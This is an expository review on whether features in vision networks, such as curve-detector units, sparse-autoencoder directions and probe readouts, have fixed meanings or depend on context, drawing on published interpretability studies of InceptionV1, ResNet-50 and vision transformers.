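# Whether features learned by vision models are fixed properties or context-dependent readouts

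## What would make a visual feature fixed or context-dependent?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and computes an output such as a category, a caption, a depth map, or a set of numbers for another program to use. Interpretability researchers study how the network gets from the image to the output. They often pick one part of a network, look at the images that make it respond, and label it a detector of whatever those images share, such as curves, dog heads or glossy surfaces.

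A label of this kind implies that the part stands for the same property each time it responds. But the meaning of the response could depend on the picture, the light, the camera's position or the method the researcher used to find it. Anyone who relies on the label to explain or edit a model needs to know whether that meaning changes and what it depends on.

### Units, patch tokens and features

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, and a model is "frozen" when its weights no longer change. The activations of any part of the model are the numbers that part produces for a given image.

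In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights across the image. A unit (also called a neuron or a channel) uses the same weights at every position and outputs a single number at each one. With a 5-by-5 grid, each output of a first-layer unit depends only on a 5-by-5 square of pixels. A second layer of the same kind extends this to 9 by 9 pixels. Outputs in early layers therefore depend on only a small part of the image, and that part grows only with depth.

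Vision transformers work differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, so that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. The model turns each square into a list of numbers, the patch token, and adds numbers that encode the square's position. It also keeps one extra token for the image as a whole. The layers then update every token by self-attention. From each token the layer computes three shorter lists, called the query q, the key k and the value v. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all the tokens, converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

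A = softmax(qkᵀ / √d)

new content for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of a query. The layer recomputes the shares A for every image, while the stored weights stay the same. A token for a square of sky can therefore carry information about a boat on the far side of the picture, starting from the first layer.

Trained models use this freedom. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far across the image attention reaches, averaging over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all of them drew on the whole image. Yet even in the final block, a token resembled the image patch at its own position more than it resembled other patches, partly because skip connections carry each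 token forward alongside its update.

The parts of an image that could affect an activation may not all affect it, and researchers call the parts that do its effective receptive field. This matters when labelling features. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) warn in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patch where a feature responds most strongly often accompanies the cause of the response without being the cause.

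The word "feature" has no agreed definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses (a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit) and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as any rule that assigns one number to an input, and kept the term "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Here, a feature is a unit or a direction that someone takes to stand for something in the image or the world. A direction w is a weighted combination of units, and its value for activations h is the weighted sum w·h.

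Researchers turned to directions largely because a single unit can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a widely used tool for finding directions with a single meaning. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For a patch token h, it computes

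z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The list z holds the feature activations. It is usually much longer than h, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses an encoder of this form on vision transformers to find visible traits in pictures of organisms. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

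‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, penalises the use of many features at once. *Position* (2025) describes a variant called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

An SAE of this kind processes each token separately, so any influence from other patches must already be present in h. TopK also makes each feature's activation depend on the other features, because a feature can drop to zero when K others exceed it, even if its own match with the token has not changed.

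A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects labelled images, say of surfaces in and out of shadow, and trains a classifier y = Wh + b on the frozen model's activations h, adjusting only W and b. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that probes do not affect the model's training and measure only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at a given layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily accessible form, but not whether later layers use it.

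### Three things "fixed" can mean

In the plainest sense, a feature is fixed if it is a *fixed function*, meaning that the same image always produces the same activation. This is true of every feature in a frozen network, so it cannot be what researchers disagree about. Being a fixed function also doesn't determine what a feature means, because the same function can give the same number for a cat and for a car.

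A feature has a *fixed meaning* if it tracks one property of the world in all contexts. To make this exact, write an image as x = R(s, c), where s is the property of interest, c is everything else about the scene and the camera, and R is the process that turns a scene into an image. The feature f has a fixed meaning with respect to s if

f(R(s, c)) = t(s) for every c,

where t is some function that varies with s. Without that last condition, a feature stuck at zero would pass, being perfectly stable and perfectly uninformative. No real feature is likely to satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice the dispute is over how wide a range of contexts a feature can cope with, and how large its errors are. (Whether tracking a property amounts to representing it is a further question, on which philosophical accounts differ.)

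Ordinary images are a weak test of whether a feature has a fixed meaning. Olah and colleagues remarked that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates highly with an object. If nearly every dog in a collection of photographs has fur and nearly everything with fur is a dog, a dog detector and a fur detector will respond to mostly the same photographs. They will respond differently only to exceptions such as a shaved dog or a fur coat.

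A feature has a *fixed role* if it plays the same part in later computation in all contexts. Researchers rely on this idea when they support a feature's label by looking at how later units use it, as when Olah and colleagues argued that curve detectors feed units for circles and spirals. A feature's role can vary even when the weights are constant. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(2a − 3b) from two features a and b. When a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 2, and removing a would change it to 0. When a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 0 with or without a. So a affects the output in only one of these cases, although its value and outgoing weight are the same in both. Self-attention can also make a feature's role vary, because the share Aᵢⱼ that token i takes from token j depends on the other tokens in the image.

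A feature's meaning and its role can vary independently. A feature might reliably track shadows while later layers use it in some images and cancel it in others. A polysemantic unit might produce the same activation, with the same effect on later layers, whether the image shows a cat or a car. A context-dependent readout is an activation or an answer that one can interpret only by knowing the context. Evidence that something is a context-dependent readout may concern either its meaning or its role.

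### Invariance, equivariance and constancy

To test any of this, a researcher has to say what changes and what should stay the same. Let φ(x) be the activations for image x, and let g be a change to the image, such as a rotation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call φ equivariant with g if a single map M_g predicts the new activations from the old ones for every image:

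φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every x

Invariance is the special case in which M_g changes nothing:

φ(gx) ≈ φ(x) for every x

Convolutional networks have translation equivariance built in. When the image shifts, the activation map shifts with it, apart from border and sampling effects, so the activation at any one position usually changes.

Any φ that loses no information satisfies the definition of equivariance, because M_g can recover the image from the activations, transform it and apply φ again. Even a φ that only copies the pixels would qualify. For this reason, Lenc and Vedaldi also required M_g to be simple, for instance linear, so that later parts of the network could plausibly use it.

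A Sobel-X filter, which responds to changes in brightness from left to right, shows how equivariance differs from invariance. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applied this filter to all 65,536 possible 4-by-4 images of two-valued pixels. They then rotated the images and scored how well the old and new outputs determine each other, with 1 as the maximum. A half turn scored 1 because it only reverses the sign of the response, so the filter is equivariant to a half turn but not invariant to it. A quarter turn, which turns left-to-right changes into up-and-down ones, scored about 0.2. A score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but does not prove it, and networks that learn a symmetry from data, rather than having it built in, tend only to approximate it.

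*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the activations of several large trained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into activations for other programs to use, before and after rotating the image. In every encoder, the similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. This is good evidence against invariance to rotation, but the encoders could still be equivariant, because the similarity score compares φ(gx) directly with φ(x) and can fall even when the activations change in an orderly way. Equivariance can be useful. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) notes that vision researchers often contrast it with invariance to stress that an equivariant encoder keeps information about the transformation.

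Perceptual constancy is a term from the study of human vision. The Illusions Index, in *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*, defines it as the capacity to perceive a property of an object, such as its lightness or size, as independent of external conditions such as lighting or distance. A model shows constancy if its report of an object's property stays stable when the object's image changes. Constancy concerns changes in the world, while invariance can be defined for any chosen transformation g. The two often differ in difficulty. Rotating an image is a simple operation on pixels, but moving a lamp shifts shadows and highlights in ways that depend on the shape of everything in the room.

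### A worked example with paint and light

The reflectance of a surface is the share of incoming light that it reflects. It is a property of the surface and stays the same when the lamp is dimmed. In simplified units, the brightness of a matte surface in an image is its reflectance multiplied by the light that falls on it, and a camera records only this product.

A dark surface of reflectance 0.3 under a light of 200 and a paler one of reflectance 0.6 under a light of 100 both give a brightness of 60. A unit whose only input is a uniform patch of that brightness must respond identically to the two surfaces, however much training it has had, because its input is the same.

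Now put a second surface, of reflectance 0.9, next to the first and under the same light. In the bright scene the neighbour has a brightness of 180, and in the dim scene 90. Dividing the patch by its neighbour gives 1/3 for the dark surface and 2/3 for the pale one. The light has cancelled out:

(0.3 × 200) / (0.9 × 200) = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3

The cancellation works only if the light is the same on both sides. Suppose a shadow edge falls between the two surfaces, so that the pale one receives 100 and its neighbour receives 200. The ratio is now 60/180, or 1/3, and the pale surface is mistaken for the dark one. The ratio also depends on the neighbour. If the dark surface is placed beside one of reflectance 0.45, with both under the light of 200, the ratio rises to 2/3 although neither the dark surface nor the light has changed.

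| Scene | Patch | Neighbour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark surface, bright light | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 1/3 |
| Pale surface, dim light | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 2/3 |
| Pale surface in shadow, neighbour in bright light | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 1/3 |
| Dark surface, bright light, darker neighbour | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.45 × 200 = 90 | 2/3 |

The dark surface in bright light and the pale surface in shadow produce the same pair of numbers, 60 and 180, so no formula that takes only those two numbers, division included, could tell them apart. That would require more of the scene, such as the shadow's path across other surfaces, or more detail within the patch. Real patches contain more than one number, and DiMattina, Sterk and colleagues (2025) report in *Local cues enable classification of image patches* that cues within a patch help to distinguish a change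 in illumination from the boundary of an object. A local unit may therefore be able to use such cues when a shadow edge crosses its receptive field, but not when the patch is uniform.

Measuring a property consistently can therefore require a computation that depends on context. A unit that responds to a brightness of 60 has a fixed meaning if it is labelled "brightness of this patch", but not if it is labelled "pale paint". A unit that computes the ratio uses more of the image, and it tracks the paint more consistently as long as the light is even and the neighbour stays the same. Distant patches can therefore influence a feature without changing its meaning, and a feature with a small receptive field may track a property of the image rather than a fixed property of the world.

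### Three kinds of context

In the example, the ratio depends less on one kind of context, the lighting, but more on another, the neighbour.

The neighbour is part of *the rest of the image*, meaning everything in the picture apart from the object or patch in question. A feature's label may not show how much the feature depends on its surroundings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found this in SAE features of a language model, where the surroundings are words. A feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, responded mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and not to "coffee" alone, while another coffee feature depended little on context, and the labels did not indicate this difference.

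*Viewing conditions* include the light, viewpoint, distance and image quality. A model does not automatically learn to discount them. Vecchio, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Φeat* that the features of current encoders trained without labels entangle object identity with geometry and illumination. To counter this, they trained an encoder on renderings of the same material on different shapes and under different lights.

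*The question or the method* is also context, because it can change while the image and the model stay the same. "Which surface has the paler paint?" and "Which region of the picture is brighter?" can have different correct answers for one photograph, and a model that takes questions in words has to tell them apart. The choice of analysis method can also change the result. *How to Probe* (2025) trained linear probes on the same frozen network with two different training objectives, and one objective yielded better explanations than the other. In measuring equivariance, Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled a filter's outputs without losing any information. A score based on shared information stayed at its maximum, while a widely used score based on geometric similarity fell towards chance.

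## Does a single unit detect the same thing whenever it fires?

The best evidence that one unit can have a fixed meaning comes from InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014. It learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and curves are not among those categories. Yet in 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported a family of units in a fairly early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation.

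Researchers widely accepted that early layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted that any unit detects something as complex as an ear or a face. The team chose curves because they fall between the two in complexity. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that detect them are close enough to the pixels that a researcher can trace their connections back to the image.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

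Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units detect curves, and recommended the same set for testing other features:

1. Feature visualisation. A program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting images reliably contain curves.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs with the strongest responses contain curves in the expected orientation. Those with moderate responses mostly contain flawed or tilted curves.
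3. Synthetic examples. Drawn curves produce strong responses only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not produce them at all.
4. Joint tuning. As a photograph rotates, the response of one unit fades and that of the unit for the next orientation grows.
5. Implementation. The weights leading into a curve detector form a readable algorithm. At each point along the arc, earlier units for small curves in a similar orientation raise the response, and those for the opposite orientation lower it.
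6. Use. Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the way their labels would predict.
7. Handwritten circuits. Researchers who understand the algorithm can set the weights themselves and get units that behave much like the trained ones.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the seventh test in full in *Curve Circuits*. They used a short program to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, producing curve detectors that approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade units handled colour and texture poorly, however, so the researchers' algorithm explained the trained units' response to shape better than their indifference to those other properties.

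The team distinguished several things people may mean when they say a unit detects curves. Causality means that the unit responds to curves themselves, not to something that usually accompanies them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. A unit that satisfied all three would come close to having a fixed meaning.

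Drawn curves are a good way to test whether a unit responds to curves in general, because the researcher controls everything in the picture. It is harder to show that the unit responds only to curves, because nobody can list every other kind of image that might activate it. Olah and colleagues accepted that their arguments don't rule out a second kind of stimulus that is rare or produces weaker responses.

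### The tests on unit 3b:379

The same team then spent months studying the curve family and examined one member, 3b:379, most closely. This unit fires, meaning its activation is above zero, in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. Its activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

To find out what drove the unit in each of the photographs with the strongest responses, the researchers calculated the contribution of each earlier unit, which is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. Images made from these contributions showed the curves in the photographs. Many of the photographs showed clocks, so someone who looked only at whole pictures might have called the unit a clock detector.

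One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. He drew a fixed number from each band of activation, so that weak and strong responses were equally represented, and used four categories: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the expected orientation. The categories separated cleanly by activation. Some images he had classed as unrelated still made the unit fire, but the contribution images revealed faint curves in many of them, and the team attributed these cases to labelling error. That is plausible, especially as he had begun to see afterimages of curves, but the contribution images are not an independent check. The earlier units that contribute most detect lines and small curves, so a picture of their contributions is likely to contain curves whether or not the original image does.

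Drawn curves gave cleaner results. The best one drove the unit to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and changing the colour or brightness hardly affected the response. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It even responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is treated as a curve of infinite radius. It also responded to angles when one arm lined up with part of the expected arc, and the response rose as the researchers rounded the corner. The activation is therefore better understood as a degree of match to an arc than as a binary signal that a curve is present.

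The same drawings produced the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the label. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the response by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and expected even larger effects from some of the far more numerous possible changes to individual pixels. So the unit can react sharply to tiny changes in shape, the property its label describes, even though it withstands large changes in colour, which is irrelevant to the label.

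A further difficulty concerns the many weak responses. Clear curves are rare in photographs, and most of the time when 3b:379 fires, it fires weakly. A plain count of firings would therefore make the unit look like a poor curve detector. The researchers chose to weight each response by its size, using the fact that the average activation is a sum over all possible values a, each multiplied by its probability p(a):

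E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

They then measured each category's share of this average. Suppose a unit fires 100 times, once at strength 100 for a curve and 99 times at strength 1 for other things. Curves account for 1% of the firings but about half (100/199) of the total activation. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the average.

The argument for this measure is that later units add up activations multiplied by weights, so a response of 100 moves the sum a hundred times as far as a response of 1. Strong responses matter even more where the network keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood, as many convolutional networks do at some layers. However, how pure the unit looks depends on the measure, since it would look noisy if every firing counted equally and almost pure if only the strongest counted. The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and misfires,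 but the figure alone is not enough to confirm or rule out that explanation.

A unit can seem to respond to unrelated things until it gets a better label. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team concluded that it was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions, which accounts for both the curve responses and the extra ones.

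### What feature visualisation can establish

The claim of causality is based partly on feature visualisation, since everything in the optimised image is there because it raised the unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined how much such images reveal about the way a unit responds to photographs in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023).

They began by building networks that deceive the method. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to a new unit

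A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E = 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, while its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a false visualisation in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same visualisation without reducing accuracy.

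Few people would expect anyone to tamper with a network like this, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer, which each represent a known class, and compared the activations these images caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for the visualisation of a cat were no closer to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

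Geirhos and colleagues then proved a limit on any method that provides only the images that activate a unit most and least, along with those two activations. Someone who knows only the two activations can guess their midpoint for any new image and never be wrong by more than half the range. For any unit and any rule for predicting activations from the visualisation, there is another unit with an identical visualisation for which the rule errs by at least half the range on some image. In the worst case, the visualisation therefore predicts the unit's behaviour no better than guessing the midpoint.

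This result limits what visualisations can guarantee, but it does not show that trained units are typically so misleading. The check on the unmodified network covered only last-layer units, so it is only indirect evidence about curve detectors. Still, the result means that the drawn stimuli and the weights are stronger evidence for the causal claim about curves than the visualisations are. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisation for forming hypotheses but advise against using it to confirm them.

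### Responses below the maximum

Many automatic methods for labelling units look only at the images that each unit responds to most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect those images account for. They set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error score changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

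| Images, ranked by the unit's activation | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top tenth | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

The images that activate a unit most strongly matter more than average ones, particularly in later layers, but most of the unit's effect comes from other images, and their content can be quite different. Unit 136 in the last block of the network responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals, which labelling methods miss if they use only the top images. Unit 140, by contrast, responds to birds at all activation levels, though to different kinds at different levels.

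*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes one of those labelling methods and reports a similar pattern. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Units for simple properties such as colour were more consistent than units for complex ones. Part of the drop in fit is unavoidable, because a collection may not contain enough pictures of a rare object to fill the top 5%.

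Oikarinen and Weng also averaged each unit's activation over all positions in the image, so an image can rank low even if a small object in one corner strongly activates the unit. This averaging may account for some of the apparent change in meaning, but it is unlikely to explain a switch from snow to dogs. Richer labels also leave much of the units' behavior unexplained. When Oikarinen and Weng described each unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, the predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.38 for ResNet-50, about twice the correlation earlier methods achieved. When they replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones, the result scored 0.07, where 0 is the score for using a constant average and 1 is perfect, so their descriptions still omit most of what affects the output.

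### Several meanings in one unit

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, even at high activations. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property shared by all three and found none. Visualisations of the unit showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The researchers distinguished polysemantic units like this one from units that respond to several versions of one thing, such as a unit that detects dog heads facing either way.

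Polysemantic units make a network much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't study any one of them separately.

One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues found a dedicated car detector in layer mixed4c, a unit that responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such unit, and the car signal is spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a network can store extra features with some interference between them. The interference does little harm if cars and dogs seldom appear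 together.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, give an example of how later layers can still recover a feature. Suppose unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each outputs 1 when it fires, a later unit that computes

ReLU(A + B − 1)

gives 1 for a car wheel and 0 for any of the other objects alone. The activation A = 1 is a context-dependent readout, because its meaning is open until one knows the value of B. The system also has a characteristic failure. If a cat's ear and a dog's nose fall in the same part of the picture, A and B both fire and the later unit reports a wheel.

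The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic units. For example, two units might store one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in (1, −1). Both features affect both units, so neither unit has a single meaning, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere and a change of axes recovers them exactly. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no change of axes can recover them all exactly.

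It is hard to measure how common these units are. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) scored units in ResNet-50 by whether the 50 image patches that activate them most strongly fall into distinct groups that people can name. Units in the last block scored clearly higher than those in the block before. But the score's baseline for group quality comes from rotating all the data points together, which preserves the distances between them and so cannot remove any grouping. Using 40 patches instead of 50 also changed the ranking of units considerably.

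In a more informative test, they replaced the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring units. A patch from the same group raised the unit's activation, while one from the unit's other group lowered it. If the unit responded to either kind of patch regardless of context, the second swap should have made little difference. The patch's surroundings may therefore help determine which kind of patch the unit responds to.

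### Splitting a unit by what drives it

A polysemantic unit might still be made up of parts that each have one meaning. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the idea that different meanings reach a unit through different earlier units. For each of the 100 images that most activate unit k, they calculate how much every unit i in the previous layer contributed:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

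Here Aᵢ is the earlier unit's activation, and the derivative measures how strongly the later unit's activation Aₖ depends on Aᵢ. A clustering algorithm then groups images with similar lists of contributions, and each group defines a "virtual" unit. One unit in ResNet-50 separated into a virtual unit for lipstick and another for wild boar.

An older approach, grouping images by the layer's activations, worked less well. Those activations reflect everything in the picture, so two images that activated a unit for the same reason, such as vegetation on the horizon, could end up in different groups because one also contained a boat or an aeroplane. The contributions exclude anything that does not affect the unit.

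PURE requires the researcher to fix the number of groups beforehand. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that sets this number automatically for each unit. The method also uses no rules specific to one type of network, which allowed the first systematic comparison of polysemantic units in convolutional networks and transformers.

The virtual units of PURE exist only in the analysis, and nobody can switch one off inside the model. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn them into real ones by dividing up the incoming weights. Suppose a unit computes 2p + 3q + r, where p comes from a dog detector, q from an ocean detector, and r from a unit that responds to both. DUNE would replace it with two subunits:

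dog subunit = 2p + ½r

ocean subunit = 3q + ½r

The subunits sum to the original value for every image, so the rest of the network behaves exactly as before. Sparse autoencoders, by comparison, only approximate activations, and inserting the approximation can make a model perform worse. Bağcı and colleagues tested their method on several models, including DINOv2, and used the subunits to steer a vision-language model's answers.

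Any division of the weights would add up to the same total, even one that gave each subunit half of every weight, so the exact sum does not show that this division is the right one. The evidence for the dog and ocean interpretation is that the images that activate each subunit are more alike than those that activate the whole unit. Because the grouping starts from the strongest responses, it could miss a meaning that appears only at lower activations, such as the dogs of unit 136.

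These methods show which earlier units were active, and that context makes the original unit's activation interpretable. The unit still has no fixed meaning on its own, because its activation is a single number that may come from a dog or an ocean.

### Looking for cleaner directions

Another reply is that individual units were the wrong thing to examine, because directions across many units are what have single meanings. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers. The known curve detectors had left gaps at orientations to which no unit responded. Several features found by the autoencoders filled these gaps and responded to drawn curves much as the known detectors do.

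Gorton also split units with mixed responses into separate features. A unit that responded to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty on using many features at once, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve ones grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature came from the autoencoder, not InceptionV1. This result also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Bağcı and colleagues note that repeated runs of a standard sparse autoencoder can also give different features.

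Gorton called the work a very early report and supported it with examples rather than a systematic count. The examples covered weak as well as strong activations, which avoids the error of judging a feature only by the images that activate it most strongly. They also show that the units the earlier team studied, though real curve detectors by most of that team's tests, carried only part of the network's information about curves.

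### Directions that hold only within a region

Even a clean direction may not keep its meaning at every strength. A ReLU network applies the same linear function as long as the same units are on, and the function changes when a unit switches on or off. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a flat-sided region of activation space, called a polytope. Black and colleagues argue that a direction is sure to keep its meaning only within one such region, or within a group of neighbouring regions where the network treats it similarly.

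How strongly a feature fires can change the network's answer. Suppose a feature's activation, a, is the input to two later units, u = a and v = ReLU(3a − 6). When a = 1, u is 1 and v is 0. When a = 4, u is 4 and v is 6. If the network picks the larger unit, its answer changes from u to v, although the feature has only become stronger. Black and colleagues saw this in InceptionV1, where scaling up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the classification to cheetah.

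They tested three predictions. If regions carry single meanings, groups of nearby activations should be easy to label, and most of the groups they found were. Boundaries between regions should also be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and they were, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew in later layers. Finally, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation crosses many boundaries. This held only partly, because boundaries were densest as activations were scaled down towards zero, but many class changes occurred as activations were scaled up, where boundaries were sparse.

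Directions that the team extracted with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, mostly had a single meaning across many regions, which favours the simpler view. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the polytope account is useful enough to justify its complexity, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. The account may be most useful as a practical warning that a label established at ordinary activations may not hold when someone multiplies a feature tenfold to steer a model.

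### Shared units in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks of the 2010s, which are much smaller than current models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied the question in vision transformers with up to five billion parameters. They looked for units that recur in separately trained models. They matched two units from different models if each was the other's most highly correlated unit in the opposite model, based on activations across 50,000 generated images.

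The number of matched units grew roughly as the number of units in the model raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend. As models grew, the shared units also became more selective, responding to narrower and more coherent sets of inputs, while the other units remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this difference by proposing that features compete for units. In their account, features that greatly reduce the model's errors each get their own unit, and these units are similar across models. Less useful features share units, in mixtures that differ from one model to the next.

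On this evidence, larger models contain more units that resemble the curve detectors, but also a growing majority of units that a single label is unlikely to describe accurately. Finding a similar unit in several models doesn't establish what it detects, because a fur detector in one model could match a dog detector in another, as Olah and colleagues had warned.

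## How does the rest of the image enter a local feature?

A researcher who wants to know why a unit in a convolutional network fired can look at the part of the image that the unit covers, but Han and colleagues warned that in a vision transformer the cause may lie in a different patch.

### How distant evidence reaches a patch token

Take a photograph of pills spilled on a bare floor, and a feature that fires when a token holds more than 1 unit of content along some direction w. At first no token holds any. In the next self-attention layer, the weights that compute each token's value can turn "pills" into content along w. Suppose the value from the pill token holds 5 units of it and the other values hold none. The layer then works as follows:

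1. The query of one floor token matches the key of the pill token closely, so the floor token takes 80% of its new content from there and receives 0.8 × 5 = 4 units.
2. The query of the pill token matches other keys better. The pill token takes only 10% of its new content from itself and receives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units.
3. The feature subtracts its threshold. Its activation is ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 on the floor and ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0 on the pills.

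The feature fires on the bare floor, but editing the pills out of the photograph would reduce its activation there to zero. Later layers can pass the content on, so evidence may also reach a token through a third patch. The attention map of a single layer can therefore miss the source.

This mixing increases with depth. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features by hand, covering every layer of three vision transformers. In the early layers, most features responded to patterns within a single patch. One of them activated on L-shaped corners that fell inside a single patch, but not on the same corners when the patch grid split them. A feature in a later layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals, which requires information about the surrounding head.

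The corner detector is as local as a feature can be, but it has no fixed meaning. Moving the camera enough to shift the image by a few pixels would change the detector's response without changing the corner.

### Finding the patches that drive a feature

Han and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer vision encoder trained to match images with their captions. To find the patches that drive one activation, they used attribution methods, which divide an output among the inputs that produced it.

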